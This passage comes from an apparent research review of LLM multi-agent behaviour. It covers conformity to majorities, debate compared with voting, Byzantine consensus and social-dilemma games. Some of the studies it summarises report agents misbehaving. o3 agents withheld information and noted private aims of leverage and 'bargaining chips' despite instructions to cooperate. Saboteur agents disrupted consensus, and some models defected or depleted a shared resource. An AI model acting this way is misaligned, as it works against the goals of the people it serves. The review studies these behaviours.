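Both titles compare the agents with people. The human figure is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain informal groups of roughly 150 to 300. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar based it on the relation between brain structure and group size in primates. It concerns relationships that people keep up over years, whereas the experiment concerns how many agents can become unanimous about a letter when each sees a complete list of votes. A fair comparison would show a thousand people the same list. The critical size also limits only unanimity,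 so a group slightly above it may still have nearly all its members on one side. The result therefore shows that some models follow a majority very consistently, but it provides little evidence about whether they can sustain a larger society than people can. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

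### When the options mean something

An agent choosing between k and z has little reason to resist the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social. They used nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its minimum. The same curve fits almost all of them once it includes a bias *h* towards one of the opinions:

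*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The bias works like a head start. An agent with *h* = 0.2 treats a 60–40 majority against its preferred opinion as a tie.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first. When about 90% of them started on the second, virtually every group stayed there. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the same model always came back to renewable energy. The difference depends on whether *h* is smaller than a critical value,

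*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At *β* = 2 the critical value is 0.27. A group whose bias is weaker than that can remain stuck on the opinion its members would otherwise reject. The share of opinion pairs below the critical value was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

Evenly divided groups followed their bias, so a group needs a push to reach the opposite opinion. Adding 35 committed agents to a group of 50 provided that push. After the 35 were removed, the others kept the new opinion. They had no memory of the committed agents, but the list of current choices was enough to preserve the opinion. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents could not produce a lasting change.

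*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) provides the newest evidence on individual conformity. It tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 4 Argon and 3.8 Flash. Each model first filled the gap in a sentence such as "the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ___" 100 times. It then chose between words, with and without seeing a list of invented participants who had all picked the word it had favoured less.

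With ten such participants, the model chose their word 49 percentage points more often if it was one the model sometimes wrote unprompted. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word far in meaning. For words the model sometimes wrote unprompted, a single participant raised the rate by 22 points, and ten participants had little more effect than five. With ten participants, the increase for these words was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5 (33 points) and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash (73). These were isolated choices with no group interaction, but they suggest that current models still follow a majority only when its answer seems plausible.

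### Averaging opinions over a network

Agents in a discussion exchange arguments, and each may hear only a few others. The classical model of such exchanges, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, represents each opinion as a number. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

*μ*ₖ(*t*) = Σₗ *a*ₗₖ *μ*ₗ(*t* − 1),

where *a*ₗₖ is the weight that agent *k* gives to agent *l*, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

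Suppose one agent is fully in favour of a proposal (1) and another is fully against it (0). In each round, the first gives 80% of the weight to its own opinion, the second gives 60% to its own, and each gives the rest to the other's. After one round their opinions are 0.8 and 0.4, and the gap between them shrinks to 0.4 times its previous size every round. Their opinions converge to 2/3, which is nearer to the more stubborn agent's starting point.

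The model predicts the final opinion and the speed of convergence for any connected network in which at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. The final opinion is an average of the initial ones, weighted by each agent's influence. The speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, *λ*₂, which is 0.4 in the example. Disagreement halves about every ln 2/(−ln |*λ*₂|) rounds, or about every 6.6 rounds if *λ*₂ is 0.9.

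In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions with 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. The agents discussed one of eight topics, such as bitcoin, euthanasia or remote work, for 80 rounds. The prompts assigned each agent an initial stance and told it how much weight to give its own opinion. A separate model scored how strongly each message was for or against the topic.

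The agents usually came close to agreement, and disagreement halved about as fast as the theory predicts. But the DeGroot prediction of whether a group would end up for, neutral or against was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. In discussions of bitcoin, groups that started mostly in favour could end up against, while groups that started against stayed there. Veganism showed the opposite pattern. The outcome depended far more on the topic and the model's own leaning than on the agents' starting opinions.

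The theory's success in predicting speed is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the prompts told agents roughly how to average. When Yazici and colleagues removed the numerical weights, the final spread of opinions doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theory's failure to predict the final opinion is easier to interpret, because DeGroot's equation has no term for a preference that every agent shares and keeps returning to. In the majority-following curve, *h* represents that preference. The agents' starting stances were also set only by instructions, and a model may drift back to its usual view as the conversation gets longer.

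### Biased consensus in debates

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question independently, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Developers use debates to improve decisions, and a shared leaning could spoil that purpose. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied the problem with an equation similar to the one for the majority force:

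*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh{[*λρN m*(*t*) + *b*]/*T*} + noise.

Here *λ* is an agent's conformity to each peer it sees, *ρ* is the share of the group it sees, *b* is its own bias, and *T* is the temperature. By the same reasoning that gave *β* = 1, a small bias grows into a collective one when *λρN*/*T* exceeds roughly 1. Debates usually have three to ten agents, so the change around this threshold is gradual.

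In one test, GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommending investments at a temperature of 0.1 converged within a round or two on portfolios dominated by American stocks. The concentration was weaker at higher temperatures. GPT-3.5 agents acting as judges also converged, favouring answers that GPT-3.5 had written. Identical agents at a low temperature will give similar answers even without talking to each other, so growth in the bias after the first round is better evidence of mutual influence than the final level of agreement.

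Mixing models weakened the effect. Okawa compared groups that each ran on a single model (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3) with mixed groups, while varying an artificial bias towards one of two symbols. The average final opinion ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Okawa's equation closely predicted the mixed results using only measurements from the single-model groups. Models that respond differently to the same majority switch opinions at different points, so a mixed group can stop at partial agreement.

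The threshold needs more caution. The GPT models' fitted conformity, *λ*, was negative, and a negative *λ* can never cross the threshold, so by the paper's own equation their agreement must come mostly from a bias they already share. The formula also implies larger groups are more prone to biased consensus, but in the experiments with k and z, the majority force usually fell as groups grew. The studies also disagree about temperature. De Marzo and colleagues found that settings between 0.2 and 1.0 made no relevant difference to the curve.

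### Debate compared with voting

Debate is supposed to improve answers because agents can correct one another. A simple test is to compare debate with a vote in which the same number of agents each answer once, without discussion, and the most common answer is chosen. Voting alone can improve accuracy. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 68% of the time.

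In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison on seven question sets, with five agents running on small models from 2024. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and voting 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Much of Qwen's gap between voting and debate came from arithmetic, and on medical questions debate did slightly better than voting.

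Choi and colleagues also offer a proof of why debate might add nothing. Suppose an agent's belief is equivalent to 6 votes for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and it hears five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, three will be right and two wrong. Adding them gives 9 votes to 6, which is still 60%. A single debate may raise or lower belief in the right answer, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes it a martingale. The proof assumes that agents count answers and do not judge the reasons behind them. Debate should help if agents can recognise a good argument, and experiments are needed to find out whether they can.

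In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of peers from the changes agents make when they reconsider alone. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. When they disagreed on a question, each agent reconsidered its answer in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. Agents changed 37% of their answers when alone. Of the answers they kept when alone, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when agents saw only the others' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

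Reading the others' reasoning made individual agents somewhat more accurate than reconsidering alone (45.9% against 42.2% on the disputed questions). But it did not improve the group's vote, which was right on 77.35% of all questions in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full exchange corrected 107 group answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more text.

Mixing different models helps a group overturn a wrong majority, but it does not much change how debate compares with voting. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models, most of them small, because leading models already score too high on standard questions to leave enough room for improvement. On four tasks, three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, against 84.8% for a vote over nine independent answers, and the debate processed 3.4 times as much text. Mixed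 teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams running on a single model, but they scored about one point below a vote among independent answers from their own members.

Some results favour debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), a modified debate that gave agents a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence beat voting with the same number of model calls on all three models tested. That fits the proof by Choi and colleagues, since debate can raise expected accuracy if something gives right answers more influence than wrong ones.

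Without such help, agents are much more likely to accept an answer when more of their peers give it. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent was right 14% of the time when one peer was right, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. A unanimous verdict from agents that have read one another's answers may therefore provide little more evidence than the first few answers did.

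Agreement before any discussion is better evidence, but agents running on the same model can share a mistake. *Remember and Reweight* tests debate on questions that most of the Qwen3 8B agents initially got wrong. On the economics questions in this set, all three debate methods ended with less than 10% right. A vote on the agents' first answers would also have failed, because the majority was already wrong.

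## Task experiments: agreeing and working together on instruction

Task experiments instruct agents to pursue a shared goal, such as agreeing on a number or earning as much as possible for the team, whereas nobody told the agents in the naming game and the opinion experiments to bring their group to agreement. Agents that fall short of the goal may be unable to do what the prompt asks, or able to do it but not act on it. The most useful experiments distinguish between these two causes of failure.

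### The consensus problem in computing

Computer scientists have studied agreement of this kind since about 1980, because machines that keep copies of the same records must agree on them even when some machines fail. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, list the three standard requirements for a solution:

- Validity: if a correct member decides on a value, some correct member proposed that value.
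- Agreement: no two correct members decide on different values.
- Termination: every correct member eventually decides.

Dropping one of these requirements makes the problem trivial, because every machine could always answer zero if validity weren't required, or never answer if termination weren't.

A Byzantine member is one that may do anything, including lie or tell different members different things. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If every member can message every other and messages arrive on time, a method that guarantees agreement among *N* members, *B* of them Byzantine, exists if and only if

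*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

Suppose three booking agents must agree on a meeting time, and one of them may be lying. Agent 1 hears "ten" from Agent 2, but Agent 3 reports that Agent 2 said "eleven". Agent 1 cannot tell whether Agent 2 gave two different times or Agent 3 misreported what Agent 2 said. With a fourth agent, Agent 1 has three accounts of what Agent 2 said and can accept the majority answer.

The condition guarantees only that a suitable method exists. Agents that choose their own moves may not find it.

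### Agents told to agree on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) used a game to test whether LLM agents can reach agreement. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and no number is worth more than any other. In every round, each agent sees the others' latest proposals and short justifications, proposes a number, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds only if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

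Without Byzantine members, agents can easily solve this game by announcing their starting numbers and all adopting the smallest, yet only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, both small models from 2025. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failures were timeouts, and groups rarely stopped on an invalid result.

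Groups of Qwen3-14B agents succeeded in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, and in 75.4% when it did not. Every agent was honest in both cases. The warning may not explain the whole difference, because the other prompt also assured the agents that everyone was honest and told them to trust one another.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four LLM saboteurs to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse, again mostly through timeouts. Groups with up to three saboteurs satisfied the classical condition (with three, there were 11 agents, which is more than 3 × 3 + 1). The saboteurs were also weaker than the theory allows, because they had to send everyone the same message.

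*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether a classical remedy would help. Its 15 honest agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024. The condition holds for this group with up to seven saboteurs, but the agents often failed to reach agreement when there were only two. In one set of experiments, with ten runs for each number of saboteurs, they agreed seven times with no saboteurs, once with two and three times with four.

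The remedy is a filter that removes the *B* smallest and *B* largest proposals before an honest agent sees them. If *B* is 2 and the proposals are 1, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24 and 49, the agent sees only 20, 21 and 23. With the filter, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

This is good evidence that the filter works, but not that the agents can agree on their own. In another test, the filter removed six proposals from each end although there were no saboteurs, and agreement rose from six runs in ten to all ten. Each agent was then left with only two or three numbers from the middle of the range, so most of the agreement came from the filter. The saboteurs were also told to push towards the extremes, which are the values the filter discards. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur proposing numbers within the honest range could evade it.

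### Why these groups fail where others agree

Agents told to agree in the Byzantine game often fail, although populations in the naming game settle on a shared letter without being asked to. Several differences between the experiments may explain this. Most of the naming-game groups ran on much larger models, and they chose among 2 to 26 options instead of 51. They also had no validity rule, which in the Byzantine game excludes natural compromises such as the average of the starting numbers. And they never had to decide when to stop, because the researchers recorded when the group agreed. In the Byzantine game, agents can all hold the same number and still time out if too few of them vote to stop.

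The validity rule and the stopping vote cannot be the whole explanation, because Anand and Pappas used neither. They counted a run as a success if all the honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds, and groups without saboteurs still failed in 10% to 40% of runs. Timing may also matter, because agents in the Byzantine game all propose at once, while those in the opinion experiments with k and z updated one at a time. When all propose at once, two agents can each switch to the other's number and still disagree.

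Small models can do well at simpler kinds of agreement. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested seven small models on dividing goals among a team of agents. With five of the models, agents whose choices conflicted agreed on a resolution at the first attempt more than 90% of the time. Gemma 4 12B reached 99.0%, although it is smaller than Qwen3-14B. However, most of these conflicts involved only two agents, and none of the consensus studies here used a leading model of 2026.

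### When agreement is firm enough to act on

A group that reasons about a problem has the additional difficulty that its members keep changing their minds. Suppose the correct answer is 13, and three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. A program that accepted the first majority would return 17, which is wrong.

Ruan and colleagues' protocol, Aegean, uses ordinary code rather than the agents to decide when to stop. It accepts an answer only when enough agents have given it for enough rounds in a row. With three agents, the default is two agents for two rounds. On school-level arithmetic problems, accepting a majority after one round gave 85% accuracy, and waiting for a second round gave about 98%. Waiting for a third or fourth round took longer without improving accuracy.

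Agents can settle on a stable answer that is wrong. Ruan and colleagues prove that successive answers never get worse, but the proof assumes that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. To support this assumption, they report that Llama 3.1 8B improved from 43% to 79% on a test of general knowledge after seeing answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek-R1 barely changed after seeing Llama's. However, Hao and colleagues found that agents in debates sometimes give up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, so the assumption does not hold in general.

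### Helping when help is free

Agreeing on a number tests whether agents can coordinate, but not whether they will help one another. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed an experiment in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can request, send and submit as much as it likes, and it keeps a copy of anything it sends.

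Only the agent that submits a task earns money for it, so agents neither gain nor lose money by sending information. But each agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. A simple program completes about 204 tasks by requesting everything it needs, sending whatever others ask for and submitting finished tasks immediately.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. A low score when the program makes all the requests suggests that agents are not sending what others ask for. When the program instead answers all the requests, a low score suggests that agents cannot ask for the right pieces or submit their tasks properly. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total. All the models are from 2025.

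| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. Its agents did almost perfectly when others' help was guaranteed, but poorly whenever they had to help others. In 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting, they mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting their own tasks first. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although it had nothing to gain by bargaining. The researchers found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash's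 agents, by contrast, usually helped but were poor at asking and submitting.

The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. Automating the requests should have made the work easier, but its score fell from 50% to 17%. Its agents submitted only 61% of the tasks they had the information to finish, compared with 95% before, and hardly any of their notes mentioned withholding. The many automatic requests may have confused them.

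Two remedies make the distinction even less clear. One adds explicit steps to the prompt, telling agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit when ready. The other pays the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent. The bonus worked better for o3, which went from 34 tasks to 100, compared with 63 with the steps. But GPT-5 mini, which also looked unwilling, improved more with the steps, going from 79 to 157, compared with 137 with the bonus. Some of what looks like unwillingness may therefore be a failure to work out what "cooperate" requires.

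The title refers to cases such as o3, which did worse than the weaker o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between general capability and performance on the task, but they tested only eight models, which is too few to rule one out.

Stronger models did communicate more in a later experiment, which included no instruction to cooperate. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested 13 models, most of them released in the second half of 2026. Five copies of the same model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could test each function at only eight points. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to maximise its own score and mentioned a message board, but they did not reveal that the other agents had the same functions. By pooling their results,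 the agents could have had up to 40 data points per function.

With the board, Gemini 4 Argon's average score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect and always guessing zero scores 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never posted, and the rest gained little or nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 agents mostly posted summaries after finishing. In one Argon run, an agent asked the others to hold their queries until it had screened the functions, and they then divided the remaining tests among themselves.

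These agents could benefit from sharing if others shared in return, so their messages don't show that they would help without expecting anything back. Sol agents seemed to respond to that prospect. With 16 queries per function, they posted about 32 messages per run after first reading a peer's message if all their functions were the same, and about 8 if none were. Nobody had asked these agents to help, so silence doesn't show that they were unwilling to.

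### Agents that succeed alone and fail in pairs

Willing agents can still fail if they misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six maze. Each copy hid different cells, so the two together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but nobody told them how to describe the maze or whose turn it was to propose a move. The score was the share of the shortest route they completed.

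The researchers tested 32 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. Combining two partial maps could explain part of this drop, so the researchers also gave both maps to a single agent. About a third of the models did worse with two partial maps than with one complete map, but most models still did worse in a pair than alone with both maps.

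In one conversation between two Grok 3 agents, the first gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. They then disagreed about whether a cell was a wall when they were talking about different cells.

Stronger models often prevent such confusion in their first message. An o3 agent began by stating where its coordinates started, listing every cell it could see and asking about the hidden ones. Pairs of o3 agents scored 0.88, while pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents scored 0.39. Mixed pairs scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. Pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents also did substantially better when o3 wrote only the opening message, but bringing in o3 later helped less.

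These results also support treating willingness to cooperate and competence at it as separate. In the free-helping task, o3 withheld information and Claude Sonnet 4 shared it readily. But o3 was one of the best partners in the maze, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48 with a copy of itself.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the comparison to 32 puzzles and 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They define the tax as the score of one agent that sees the whole puzzle minus the score of two copies that each see part of it. The weakest models lost about half of their solo performance, and stronger models lost a smaller share. The tax includes the difficulty of combining partial information, which Davidson and colleagues tested separately.

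In failed conversations, agents more often made claims that neither agent had evidence for, failed to ask for missing facts, answered without combining what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding instructions against all four faults recovered about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the loss. The faults therefore cause at least some of the failures, and instructions can help agents partly avoid them.

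The gap also appears in programming. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents that each added one feature to the same program succeeded less often than a single agent that added both, and letting them talk did not reliably help. *AgentWorld* (2026) likewise found no simple benefit from talking more. Of the paper's four main models, GPT-5 mini sent the most messages, 44 per task, but ranked third in success.

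### Agreeing too soon

A group can also fail by agreeing on the wrong answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified what went wrong in 3,211 failed discussions among agents running on open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS 120B. They then compared these failures with 500 discussions that ended in the right answer. The questions covered subjects including medicine, finance, programming and ethics.

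Reasoning errors were equally common in groups that failed and groups that succeeded, at 35%. The groups that failed were much more likely to have settled on an answer too early (71% against 20%) or to have kept misunderstanding the question after someone corrected them (60% against 8%). Failure to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of failed discussions, but this figure tells us little because a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct it. Giving agents a way to look up evidence cut failures on two sets of research questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

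Comparisons with people also suggest that agents agree too readily. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026) found that when an agent asked for opinions, the others quickly agreed and skipped the critical discussion typical of human groups. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. After adjustment for differences in how people and agents took part, the agents reached full consensus about 34 percentage points more often than the people, or 44 points with a reasoning mode switched on. Groups that agreed were not reliably more accurate.

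An agent's stated agreement may also hide a disagreement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) read concepts from models' internal activity and found that, in three of the four models tested, some agents that gave in to a unanimous majority still represented the fact behind their original answer. Strengthening that representation restored the original answer only in the Qwen models, so the representation may have had little influence on what agents did in the other models.

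Discussion had its worst results on ethical questions in the experiments by Pitre and colleagues. Across all subjects, the majority was right in about 39% of groups at the start and 56% at the end. On ethics, that share fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. A minority that began with the right answer persuaded the other agents in about 2% of ethics discussions and failed to persuade them in about 29%. "Right" means matching the dataset's labels, which record human judgments of short moral scenarios, so the groups moved away from those judgments as they talked.

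## Game experiments: cooperation when self-interest pulls the other way

Some agents in the free-helping task withheld information even though sharing it would not have hurt them. The experiments below put models, without further training, in social dilemmas, where an agent gives something up by cooperating. The models' behaviour varies widely with the goal in the prompt, the story used to present the game and the rules.

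### A shared fishery

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model share a natural resource for up to 12 months. In its fishery scenario, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The program then reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them freely. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. The researchers worded the instructions to avoid encouraging either restraint or greed.

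If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and double to 80. The next month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake.

A single agent can still profit from overfishing. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The lake then starts the next month with 80 tons. To refill it, the group must leave 50 tons in the water, so it can catch only 30 instead of the usual 50. If the agents share that 20-ton cut equally, each loses 4 tons. Over the two months, the greedy agent is 6 tons ahead, each of the others is 4 behind, and the group is 10 behind.

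GovSim also has a pasture scenario and a river-pollution scenario with the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues ran all three scenarios five times per model, using models from 2023 and 2024. The resource lasted all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs with GPT-4o, 7 with Claude 3 Opus, 6 with GPT-4 Turbo, 3 with Qwen 110B and 1 with GPT-4. Eight other models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5, exhausted the resource in every run, usually within a month or two.

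Even successful groups were vulnerable to a newcomer. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three simulated months to settle into a pattern, then added a fifth whose prompt made it indifferent to the others' welfare. The share of runs that survived fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent nearly halved. In one successful run, the newcomer overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others talked to it.

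### Discussion and the universalization hint

Discussion helped in the original experiments. Agents overused the resource 21% less when they could talk, and most of what they wrote was negotiation.

A second aid is universalization, the moral test of asking "what if everybody did this?" before acting. GovSim applies the test by adding a warning to the agent's prompt that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated sustainable amount. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery scenario with and without this warning, three times per setting. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo could sustain the fishery either way, while smaller models failed without the warning.

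The hint raises a moral question and also gives the sustainable amount and the consequence of exceeding it. A model that needs the hint may be willing to limit its catch but unable to work out what the limit should be. Piatti and colleagues favour this explanation, and attribute most failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of a catch on the group.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed the discussion and the hint in experiments from September 2026. Their agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model released in February 2026, with its reasoning mode off, and had the goal of maximising their own long-run harvest. With an ordinary prompt, the fishery lasted an average of 5.6 of the 12 months, the pasture 2.6 and the river 1.4. In 2024, GPT-4o groups with discussion had averaged 9.3 months across the three scenarios. The two studies used different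 models, goals and prompts, so the gap does not measure the effect of discussion. Yuan and colleagues also removed discussion and the hint together, so their results do not show how much each one mattered.

They do show how much the form of an agent's reasoning matters when it cannot talk. Yuan and colleagues tried three prompts to make an agent predict what the others will do before it acts. One of these shortened the resource's life, and even the best kept it going for less than half the 12 months on average. An agent that correctly predicts the others will harvest can take that as a reason to harvest first. Their own prompt instead has the agent check whether the agents are competing for the same resource and whether whatever one takes is lost to the rest. If both are true, each should take its share. With this prompt, the fishery lasted 99% of the 12 months, the river 85% and the pasture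 72%.

So agents using this model could preserve a commons without communicating or being told the sustainable catch. But the prompt included an instruction to look for a way to divide the resource, so the agents did not come up with the idea of sharing it themselves.

### Payoffs against moral framings

The GovSim instructions never call overfishing wrong. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, built a set of games called MoralSim in which the profitable action is also plainly unethical. One game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The other is a repeated public goods game, in which each of *N* players starts with an amount *E* and contributes *c*ᵢ of it to a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by a factor *a*, which is more than 1 but less than *N*, and divides it equally, so player *i* ends up with

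*p*ᵢ = *E* − *c*ᵢ + (*a*/*N*) Σⱼ *c*ⱼ.

If two players start with 10 units each and *a* = 1.5, both get 15 when both contribute everything. But each unit a player contributes returns only 0.75 to that player. If one player contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, the contributor gets 7.5 and the other gets 17.5.

Each game comes in a neutral version and three moral ones. In the first moral version, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, two companies choose between a clean production process and a cheaper, harmful one. In the third, two AI companies can train their models on data that violates users' privacy. If 100 users are choosing a model, each company gets 50 when both respect privacy. If only one company violates it, that company gets 75 users and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal shrinks the market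 and each gets 30.

The agents had no stated goal and could not communicate. In the main experiments, they faced a program that always cooperated or one that always defected. In half the configurations, the game ended early if the agent's payoff fell too low. The table shows the average rate of cooperation, which for public goods games is the share contributed. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

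| Model | Reasoning | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | no | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | no | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | yes | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | yes | 0.0% | 7.9% |

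In every model, moral framing raised cooperation and the risk of early termination lowered it. Cooperation in most models was highest under the contract and lowest when users' privacy was at stake. That order is odd if agents are weighing harm, since a broken contract hurts only the partner while a privacy violation hurts people outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the players' relationship explains the order, because the contract is between partners and the other two stories involve rivals. Paraphrasing the prompts changed cooperation by only about two percentage points in the two models they checked, so wording probably doesn't explain the differences between stories.

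Backmann and colleagues call the cooperation rate a morality score, but it does not distinguish inconsistency from fairness. An agent that copied each opponent's previous move would score about 50%, because half its opponents always defect. In the moral versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to this pattern, matching its opponent's previous move 76% of the time. Many people would not think less of a company for leaving a contract that its partner keeps breaking. The low scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are harder to excuse, because a model that cooperates at most 15% of the time must often be defecting against a partner that never defects.

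### Whether reasoning makes models more selfish

According to Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, two other papers from 2025 found that reasoning models are less cooperative. Li and Shirado found this in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public goods games. In the second study, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents could choose whether to join an institution that punished free-riding. Most non-reasoning models joined, but most reasoning models stayed out, and their groups contributed and earned less.

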